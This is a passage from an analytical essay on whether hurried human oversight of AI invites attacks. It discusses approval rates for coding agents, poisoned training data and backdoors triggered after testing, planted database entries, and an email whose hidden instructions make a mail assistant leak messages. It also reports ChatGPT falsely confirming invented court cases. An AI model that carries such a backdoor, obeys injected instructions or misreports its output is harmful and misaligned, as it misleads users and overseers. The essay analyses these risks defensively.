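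Attackers who know how the ranking works could spread out their steps so that alerts don't cluster, or act at regular intervals to look like routine software. Uetz and colleagues expect the ranking to remain useful because one step often sets off several detection rules at once, but they didn't test it against attackers trying to evade it. In the worked example, reading only the top tenth of alerts is better than choosing at random unless attackers can keep an alert out of that tenth more than about 61% of the time.

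Performance on past attacks can't show how close attackers would come to 61%, because the past attackers were not trying to beat this ranking. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) therefore treats the problem as a game in which attackers adapt to the defender's priorities. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) also assumes that the attacker adapts, and looks for the best way to divide a limited investigation budget among alerts.

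### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as writing and running code, and may ask permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Both posts promote an automatic check that replaces most manual approval, so Anthropic has an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

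These rates exclude approval requests that users have turned off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Like security teams that disable detection rules, these users deal with the volume of requests by turning them off.

People with more experience also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). A user who notices that an agent is slow may not notice that it is about to send a password to a stranger.

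There is less evidence about agents that do office work. Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other developers had built on its models. Almost half were in software engineering, while fields such as sales and finance each made up no more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions overall, 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. These figures don't show how often people approved the actions that agents proposed.

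### Inattention or good requests?

A 97% approval rate could mean that people approve almost anything, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that people refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then

approval rate = 1 − *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If 1% of requests are harmful and two people refuse the same share of harmless requests, their approval rates differ by only one percentage point even when one catches every harmful request and the other catches none. The approval rate therefore gives almost no information about the catch rate, *d*.

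Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, based partly on a comparison with the agent's plans for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. But people may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, while few have strong preferences about a command that lists files.

Researchers can directly measure how often people catch harmful requests by planting one. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

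Fatigue may explain the decline, but not why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. Obscure wording doesn't fully explain the misses either, because the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have had little reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects. But they refused dangerous commands more than four times as often as ordinary users refuse requests in general, so they probably weren't all approving commands without reading them.

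The share of dangerous commands that got through rose from about 83% to 95% during a session, so an attacker who waited for the 50th request would increase the expected gain, before costs, by only about 14%.

Real requests can be harder to judge than the planted ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval prompts that give no context and others that show only the raw command, which people without technical training usually can't assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, even a careful person who reads only the prompt would approve a routine-looking request to run a setup script, but approving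 it allows whatever code the script contains.

Refusing can also be more trouble than approving. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent tried another way of doing the same thing. Someone in a hurry might eventually approve a request just to stop being asked.

To find out whether people approve requests out of inattention or because the requests are good, a company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests in people's own projects, at different points in a session and for people with different amounts of experience. A high catch rate alongside 97% approval would show that most requests deserved approval. If the catch rate was low, response times might help explain why. People who approve a long command in one second haven't read it, but people who study it and still approve it may need a clearer prompt. Independent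 reviewers could also examine a sample of real approvals and refusals to count the mistakes, as reviewers of drug alerts do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A permission system that learned from a person's past decisions and treated every approval as a considered choice would give the most freedom to agents whose users had stopped reading the requests.

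## Do attackers gain more from hurried decisions?

Even an operator who never checks anything is safe from attackers if nobody has a reason to attack. The third link is the claim that short deadlines and many sources give attackers more reason to try. An attack is worthwhile when *s* × (1 − *d*) × *G* > *K*, where *s* is the chance that planted material changes the AI's answer, *d* is the catch rate, *G* is the attacker's gain and *K* is the cost of trying. Hurry could change any of these, and some of the changes would make an attack less worthwhile.

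The timer experiments already cover the catch rate, so the third link adds to the second only if hurry also affects *s*, *G* or *K*.

*Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews research on how people use AI and considers what it means for attackers. It concludes that people usually check an AI's output more closely when mistakes have serious consequences, but may skip this under a tight deadline, as in emergency triage or real-time trading. The paper mostly infers this from studies that involved no attacker. In a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on inputs designed to fool AI models, it found only nine that dealt seriously with the people using the models. The search relied partly on keywords and may have missed some, but few researchers seem to have tested what happens when an attacker targets an AI that a hurried person is using.

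### How false material reaches the AI

A deployed AI system depends on several parties that have no particular reason to trust one another. Rescorla lists the company that runs the model, the websites that supply its training data, the customers who use it, the documents they give it and the outside systems it queries. Any of them can make the whole system misbehave.

An attacker could try to mislead the relief analyst by publishing material where a developer is likely to collect it as training data. The attacker has to do this long before the flood, and can't be sure that the developer will use the material or that it will have the intended effect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a more precise version, in which somebody tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and differently only when a particular trigger appears. This lets the attacker do the work early and wait for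 the right moment.

A second route is the stored material that the AI consults, such as a database of bridges and their weight limits. An attacker can plant a false entry there months before it is used. The third route is information that arrives on the day, such as a false field report, a faked sensor reading or an email with hidden instructions. Rescorla describes an email that makes an AI mail assistant leak the user's other messages when the assistant summarises it. The user doesn't have to open the email, because the assistant reads everything.

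### More sources, more openings

When an AI reads more sources, an attacker has more places to plant a false report, but the AI also has more genuine reports to compare it with. A rough calculation with invented figures shows when each effect is larger.

Suppose the attacker has a 2% chance of being able to write to each source, and plants one false report about the bridge if any source allows it. With *n* sources, the chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Suppose also that the AI picks one of the reports that mention the bridge at random and believes it. The attacker's chance of success then depends on how many honest reports mention the bridge.

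| Sources the AI reads | Chance of an opening | Chance of a wrong answer if a tenth as many honest reports mention the bridge | Chance of a wrong answer if only one honest report does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| 40 | 55% | 11% | 28% |
| 100 | 87% | 8% | 43% |

Extra sources that report on the bridge add both openings for an attacker and protection, and the two effects roughly cancel. Extra sources about fuel stocks and clinics add only openings. The total number of sources is therefore a poor guide to safety, and an attacker would do better to lie about a remote bridge than about one that every agency has visited. Ten reports that all repeat one news story protect no better than the original story.

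Real systems may not choose at random. The open-source agents that Zhu and colleagues tested often accepted a single planted document as true. An AI that gave little weight to unconfirmed reports would be harder to fool than the table suggests.

### A deadline also rushes the attacker

Suppose the analyst receives the question at 2:00 and the AI collects its 40 reports immediately. A false report that arrives at 2:05 has no effect because it is too late to be included. An attacker who learns about the decision when the analyst does has almost no time to write a convincing report and get it included.

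The attacker can instead plant the report in advance and hope that the question comes up. In the earlier example, when the analyst checked four reports at random, a planted report brought an expected gain of 27.6 for an outlay of 5. If the attacker has to guess which bridge will matter, planting is worthwhile only when the chance of guessing right is above 5 / 27.6, or about 18%. If the analyst traces the answer to its sources, the expected gain falls to 6 and the chance has to be above 83%, which would require predicting a flood more accurately than most people could.

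An attacker could predict the deadline for a payroll run, a morning briefing or the publication of official statistics, and prepare for it. So a deadline's predictability matters to the attacker as well as its shortness. A sudden emergency is hard to prepare for unless the attacker causes it, or has had access to the system for weeks and can insert a report within minutes.

A slow decision gives the attacker more time to improve the forgery and plant supporting evidence, but it also gives other people more time to notice that the claim is false, for example because a bridge reported as destroyed is still standing. Which effect matters more depends on how long the lie would go undetected.

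### How long a lie has to last

On 23 April 2013, someone took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted at about 1:07 p.m. that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The agency issued a denial at 1:12 (Associated Press, 2013). In those few minutes, the main American share indexes fell by about 1%. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. Prices then recovered, and IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets* reports that the index ended the day up 1.04%.

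This lie lasted less than five minutes, so it could fool only people and programs that acted within that time. An investment committee that met at 2:00 would have known it was false. This is the best argument for the third link. An attacker gains nothing from a lie that anyone can disprove with a phone call if the target decides slowly, but may gain a lot if the target hurries. Hurry therefore makes some lies that take little effort worth telling. It makes much less difference to a lie that takes more effort, such as a forged database entry that nobody would question for months.

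The White House post also shows why other sources may not help people deciding in a hurry. IBTimes UK attributes the shock to the message coming from the Associated Press. No other news agency had confirmed the explosions, but traders who waited for confirmation risked selling after everyone else.

Automation played some part, probably by amplifying a mistake that people had made. Trading firms could already buy software that scored the words in news stories as good or bad for the market, and some systems could take in tweets. But most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, and Fortune (2013) reports that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, concluded that people probably made the first trades and that programs joined in once prices were falling. The programs were much simpler than today's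 language models, and nobody was relying on an AI's summary of the news.

The $136.5 billion was a brief fall in prices, and the attacker did not receive it. An attacker who had bet $10 million on a fall before posting the message and captured the full 1% would have made $100,000, and only by closing the bet before prices recovered. The damage to the victims is therefore a poor estimate of *G* for someone who wants money. Someone who wanted to cause alarm, however, succeeded without making any trades.

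How easily victims can reverse a decision also affects *G*. A deadline raises *G* only when the decision becomes final before the victim learns the truth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that stealing a bank password is much easier than turning it into money, because banks undo most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore need accomplices who receive the reversible transfer and quickly send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. Similarly, if the relief agency can radio the convoy and turn it round an hour later, the false report is worth less to whoever planted it.

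### When attackers choose to strike

Some of the best data on attackers' timing come from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 incidents that the security company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware outside business hours in the victim's local time. If business hours are 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday, the remaining hours make up about 70% of the week. Attackers therefore launched ransomware about three times as often per hour outside business hours as during them.

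These launches were spread almost evenly over the days of the week, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays, so attackers seem to prefer nights to weekends. In a larger set of attacks of all kinds since 2023, 37% began between 11pm and 3am.

The obvious explanation is that fewer people are watching at night, so attackers are less likely to be caught. Time zones may explain some of the pattern, since 11pm to 3am is 7am to 11am for someone eight time zones to the east. But Sophos found that attackers had been inside the network for a median of three days, which suggests that many had some choice about when to act.

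The data support the idea that attackers seek out weak checking, but they provide little evidence about hurried decisions, because at 2am the victim's office is nearly empty and few people are there to make decisions at all. The data also have little to do with AI. The ransomware crews wanted to lock files, not to corrupt somebody's analysis, and Sophos's responders confirmed only one case in which an attacker had used generative AI, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported.

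Payment fraud is closer to the analyst's situation because it depends on a person making a bad decision. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier and persuade an employee to send them money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts the losses at $3 billion in 2025. The law firm Adams and Reese reports 24,768 complaints, so the average loss was about $123,000. DeltaPlex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025* explains that scammers often rely on urgency and pressure, which is why the FBI advises people to "Take a Beat" before responding to unsolicited requests.

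Here the criminals create the deadline. A message that appears to come from the chief executive asks for an invoice to be paid within the hour, though it could have waited until Friday. This tactic is good evidence that criminals expect hurry to help them, but loss totals can't show whether urgent requests succeed more often than requests without a deadline. The tactic is weaker evidence that tasks with real deadlines attract more attacks. If attackers can make a slow task feel urgent, a list of an organisation's most hurried tasks may leave out some of the most likely targets.

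Most of this fraud had no confirmed connection with AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI attributed just over $30 million of the losses, about 1% of the total, to schemes that used AI-written emails or cloned voices, although it thinks its figures for AI may be too low. In these cases the criminals used the AI, and the victim was a person who believed a message. SecureWorld's article *FBI* describes criminals who follow a written payment instruction with a call in what sounds like an executive's voice. An employee who waits for confirmation by phone may then receive it from the criminals.

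Payment fraud also fits Herley's point about reversible transfers. Adams and Reese report that 86% of transactions in these schemes in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, while only 7% went through wire transfers or the US bank clearing system. Cryptocurrency settles faster than traditional payments, so a victim who realises the mistake the next morning has less chance of getting the money back.

Attackers choose times when fewer people are watching, create urgency, and sometimes move a market with a lie that lasts a few minutes. None of this shows an attacker corrupting an AI's answer because the person receiving it was short of time.

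### Why many weaknesses go unused

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users aren't in constant trouble, given how many opportunities attackers have. At the time, most people ignored most security advice, yet estimates put the share whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5%. Florêncio and Herley argue that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, counting failed attempts.

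Their example is a password based on the name of the user's dog. Knowing the name will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts are worth. Suppose, for illustration, that learning each name costs $2 of effort, 1% of the names open an account, and each opened account yields $100. The attacker spends $2 per name to gain an average of $1, so the attack loses money even though one attempt in 100 makes a large profit. People who use their dog's name are safe because most people use something else, which makes the attack unprofitable.

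Costs also depend on whether one attack can reach many victims. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, as with spam. A false report about one bridge is not scalable, since the attacker has to know the area, the agency and how its field staff write. A hidden instruction on a popular web page might be scalable, because every AI system that reads the page also reads the instruction. But such an attack reaches hurried and unhurried operators alike, so it gives the attacker no reason to look for hurried ones. Scalable attacks are also easier to notice, because they leave traces in many places.

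An attacker who can't attack everyone has to find the profitable targets. Herley shows how hard this is when they are rare. Suppose one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Herley compares this with mammograms, where a positive result is only about 14 times as common in people with cancer as in people without it.

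This is a serious problem for the third link, because outsiders can't see most hurry. A criminal can tell when it is night in Chicago and can guess when a company pays its staff, but is unlikely to know that one analyst at one relief agency has half an hour to decide and never opens the reports behind the AI's answer. Weak checking attracts only attackers who can detect it or are willing to bet that it exists.

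A language model can write 50 local-sounding reports about 50 bridges for very little money, which would make a once laborious attack easier to scale. It helps less with getting those reports into the collections that agencies use, or with turning a diverted convoy into money.

### Criminals and states

Florêncio and Herley say that their argument does not cover attackers who are after one particular target, or who value something beyond its market price. The argument therefore does not apply to most of what a hostile state would want from a military decision support system.

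Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) explains that it makes sense to spend effort on individual targets only when their value is visible and concentrated, with a few worth a great deal and most worth little. Unlike most bank customers, a headquarters that chooses military targets fits this description, because an enemy knows that it exists, roughly what it decides and how much a wrong decision would be worth.

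The catch rate hardly affects whether such an attacker tries. In the earlier example, with *s* = 0.3, *G* = 100 and *K* = 5, operators had to catch 83% of planted reports to make the attack unprofitable. If a state spends ten times as much on the attempt but values the result 100 times as highly, *K* is 50 and *G* is 10,000, and operators have to catch 98.3%. Catch rates in the alien puzzles were far below that with or without timers, so the state would attack either way. The deadline would make the attack more likely to succeed, but it would not explain why the state chose that target.

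Criminals who make small profits are more sensitive to such changes. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of ransomware victims restored their files from backups in 2024, compared with 11% in 2022, and that victims now pay less often. As their gains shrank, many groups seem to have turned to smaller organisations and launched more attacks. They looked for victims with weaker security, who did not necessarily have less time.

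Criminals and spies also work at different speeds. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security company's investigations in 2025, found that criminal groups aimed for immediate impact while sophisticated espionage groups tried to remain in a network for as long as possible. Staying in a network would solve the timing problem, because an attacker already inside can see a decision coming and plant a report before the AI collects its sources. However, espionage groups mostly want to read information, and altering it could give them away, so a group that has spent a year getting into a network might not risk its access to misdirect a single convoy.

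Discovery also limits what attackers can do later. Fan and colleagues point out that people quickly lose trust in an AI after a few conspicuous errors, and once they stop relying on it, corrupting its answers achieves nothing. Suppose each successful deception has a 50% chance of coming to light, and the agency stops using the AI when one does. The attacker would then average two successes. That is too few for someone who plans to skim a little from every shipment, but the limit would matter little to a state that cares about one decision. Fan and colleagues also note that people relax their checks when an AI has been right several times in a row, which favours an attacker who waits. Their simulation likewise suggests that well-timed attacks can achieve more than frequent ones.

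Whether people notice an error depends on what the lie leads them to do. If the lie is that a damaged bridge is open, the first driver to reach the river will find out. If the lie is that an intact bridge is down, the convoy will go to another town, and the agency may never learn that the road was clear. An attacker who chose the second lie could use the same method again the following week, against an analyst who still trusted the AI.

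## What do real failures show?

The closest known equivalent to the false bridge report is an intelligence report about a ship, although nobody seems to have planted that report. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

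Failures like this one can help test the claim if we ask, for each, what the AI contributed, how much time people had, who could have checked, and whether an adversary was involved.

### A false report in a familiar format

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes CNN's account, which relies on four anonymous sources. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

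The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Readers know to be careful with a chatbot's answer, but they assume that an analyst has weighed the sources in a standard report. The claim was no harder to verify in that format, but readers had less reason to think they needed to check it.

The report's large number of readers probably also mattered. If five people each have a 20% chance of opening the underlying intelligence and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If four of them don't open it because they assume the fifth already has, the chance falls to 20%.

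Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as reporting that officials examined the report more closely only just before a planned operation against a Chinese ship, when aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. This fits the idea that people check more when more is at stake. But such an operation gives officials an obvious moment to stop and ask questions, and most intelligence reports never lead to an operation. A false report about a less alarming cargo might have stayed in the files, where another AI could later have used it as a source.

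The public accounts don't give the time the analyst had, so the case can't show whether a deadline got in the way of checking. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias but notes that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the AI. The analyst may have accepted the AI's answer without looking at the evidence, or may have looked at the same ambiguous evidence and misread it too. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. In Schneider's view, AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

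None of these accounts mentions an adversary. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Feng (2026) adds that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The difference would matter a good deal to an attacker trying to reach it.

### What officials have confirmed about Minab

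On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media report a higher total of 168 children and 14 adults.

The official record is thin. According to Airwars, as of June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and had not admitted harming civilians. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the US had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found it at fault, but its source was an official not authorised to speak publicly. In July, 25 senators wrote that Congress had still not received the findings, which an investigator had reportedly submitted in April (Office of Senator Schiff,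 2026). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found that the findings were still unreleased in late November.

Nearly everything else about the cause comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters, and the accounts don't entirely agree.

### An error older than the software

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) explains how such a mistake could go uncorrected. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. The school building used to belong to the naval base next door. Satellite images show a wall between them by 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017.

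The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes to a building and recorded them in 2019 in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing information in, and its automated replacement is years late.

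The false information was about ten years old when the missiles struck, and people were responsible for it. Sources in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blame the analysts who compiled the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, could have revealed the school. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot such as Claude, which works within Maven, apparently had no decisive part in choosing the target.

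This is a good argument that AI did not create the error, but AI could still have helped it get through. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. A former defence official told the Post that the site was probably already on a target list, in which case the software passed on an existing mistake.

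The most direct evidence about reliance comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Officials involved in the unreleased review reportedly named overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about the site, but it did not. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes further than the findings, because they don't single out AI and the Pentagon has not published them.

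If the account is right, Central Command's staff relied on a check that the software was not making, and took the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. Most experiments don't test this form of overreliance, because their participants followed a wrong recommendation. The nearest parallel is the prescribing experiment, where people often missed a dangerous prescription when the software failed to warn them, but that software was at least supposed to look for such prescriptions.

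### The warnings at Minab

Cohen gives almost the opposite account in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writing that the military's databases did contain warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, for "expediency" according to two sources. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and included instructions to verify the intelligence again.

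In one account, people trusted software that gave no warning, and in the other, they ignored a correct warning. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one program while other staff worked in another, or if commanders saw them and junior staff did not. Only the first account describes overreliance on AI, while the second looks more like the overridden drug alerts. Nobody has reported how many other targets carried the same warning. If most did, commanders could have learned little from it about which entries were wrong.

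Striking more than 1,000 targets in a day doesn't show how long people had to review each one. Erfan reports that staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours, but they could have done much of the work before the war began. The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning, and Albergotti writes that reviewers would normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. There is also an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone started it.

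An example with invented figures shows why the weeks before the war matter more than the first day. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 targets carried a warning, and comparing a recent satellite image with the database entry took 30 minutes per target. Checking them all would take 200 hours, which is two and a half working days for ten people or 25 for one person.

The time available to check each target therefore depends partly on staffing. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Other analysts also vet targets, and the Washington Post reports that the military was bringing in more of them. But one of the Post's sources thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the intelligence analysts as well.

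Many people could therefore have checked the entry, from the analysts responsible for it to the commanders who approved the strike. Officials made checking harder by setting a deadline and choosing to work with too few staff. Even if surprise required the US to strike many targets at once, that was no reason to leave a fixed building's entry unchecked during the weeks of planning.

The military may also have learned less from the mistake than it could have. Cohen reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews noteworthy strikes in detail, but that by early July nobody had asked it to review this one. Sources said Central Command had also restricted access to what the investigators learned from interviews. But a US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace the usual review. O'Connor puts the number of targets struck in the first month at 13,000,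 and most of the people choosing them could not learn from the full findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

No account suggests that an adversary altered the database.

### Before and after Maven in Somalia

An investigation of one strike can't show whether AI makes mistakes more common overall. Shabibi's November 2026 analysis for Airwars and The Intercept tries to assess the wider effect. The US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where American special forces were stationed. Its models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI.

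The number of strikes that used Maven in its early years is classified. Outside researchers therefore can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, and have to rely largely on comparing the periods before and after the software arrived. But other things changed around the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven reached Somalia, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of the country, which alone could have increased the harm.

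Counting harm per strike would not solve the problem. Suppose that 30 strikes killed six civilians in the year before the software arrived and 60 strikes killed 12 in the year after. The average would stay at 0.2 deaths per strike even if Maven contributed to the six extra deaths by finding the targets for the 30 extra strikes. The figures would be the same if the looser rules produced those strikes and Maven contributed to none of the extra deaths.

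The analysis is more useful as evidence against the claim that AI made these strikes safer. A large improvement should be at least partly visible in the casualty figures, unless something else hid it. The analysis is much less informative about checking, because casualty figures don't record whether the people who approved the strikes looked for mistakes or how long they had to do so.

A case from Syria, which Shabibi takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, is more informative on that point. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most US surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of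 harm and never released the results of a second review.

Here the AI seems to have been right, since it detected a vehicle that was there. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was deciding that the vehicle was a threat, and somebody had to make that decision during a raid because of the detection. Without Maven, the commander might never have had to make it. An operator who checked only whether the AI's output was correct would have found nothing wrong.

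### Two accounts of Lavender

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system, is about whether people checked its choices at all. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that early in the Gaza war, military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices of suspected Hamas members, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The magazine's anonymous sources said the 20-second reviews mentioned earlier served mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

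The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that the reviews were so short.

The two descriptions of the software are easier to reconcile than the two descriptions of the people. A database that collects evidence about suspects is an aid to investigation if an officer uses it to decide where to look, but it is a target list if the officer accepts whatever name comes up. The difference is in the officer's review, which outsiders can't observe.

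Suppose the magazine's account is right and the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Checking that each person is a man would catch the women marked by mistake but miss almost all the wrongly marked men. An extra minute would not help much if officers spent it on the same check.

On this account, too, commanders had accepted the approximate error rate, so more time for review would help only if they also wanted fewer errors.

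### A crew that misread correct data

Time pressure doesn't always make people follow a machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. They launched the missiles about seven minutes after the plane took off.

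The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, as the Navy's investigators later confirmed from its data tapes, but several crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators blamed stress, and thought crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. O'Connor similarly writes that investigations attributed the disaster to errors by overwhelmed personnel.

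The display gave the plane's altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the plane was rising or falling. That check takes only a few seconds in a quiet room but is easy to get wrong in a battle, so it would be too strong to say that the crew considered the machine's answer and rejected it.

In the experiments, hurried people were less likely to follow bad AI advice if they had formed a view before seeing it. But an early view can also keep people from accepting good advice. The *Vincennes* crew formed a wrong view early and held on to it against correct data. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that hurried people stay close to whatever came first, which would explain both results.

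### Lawyers with nearly seven weeks

If deadlines stop people from checking AI's work, people should catch its mistakes when they have plenty of time. Court filings are a fairly direct test of this, because a lawyer can usually check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which the lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. On 13 January 2023, the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim. The passenger's lawyers obtained an extra month to reply and filed the response citing those decisions on 1 March.

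The passenger's lawyers had nearly seven weeks to check the cases they cited, and further chances afterwards. On 15 March the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. In April the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies, and they submitted more text written by ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, made some attempt to check the cases. He looked for one of them and could not find it, but his firm's legal database had limited coverage of federal courts. He also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the filing, relied on Schwartz and read none of the cases.

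Early users of chatbots may not have known that the software could invent a case, and Schwartz said that he didn't. That excuse has since become much weaker, but courts have dealt with hundreds of similar filings. In the notation used earlier, V is a few minutes and T − A is several weeks. Unlike the relief analyst, these lawyers had ample time to check, so people evidently skip checks even when they are not short of time.

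The filings don't rule out an effect of time pressure. A lawyer with seven weeks on the calendar may have only a few hours for any one case, and a lawyer with 60 clients has to divide the time among them, just as an analyst does with 60 assessments a day. We also don't know in how many AI-assisted filings a lawyer found and removed every invented case before submission. A better test would compare emergency motions, which lawyers may have to write overnight, with ordinary briefs by the share that contain invented citations. If the shares were about the same, the deadline would have little effect on whether lawyers file invented citations.

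### Was time the problem?

The cases differ most in how easily somebody could have found the error in the time available:

| Case | What went wrong | Time available | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Not public | Reading the underlying intelligence |
| Minab school | People left an old database entry uncorrected | Years for the entry, weeks of planning, reportedly minutes for some final work | A recent satellite image or an internet search |
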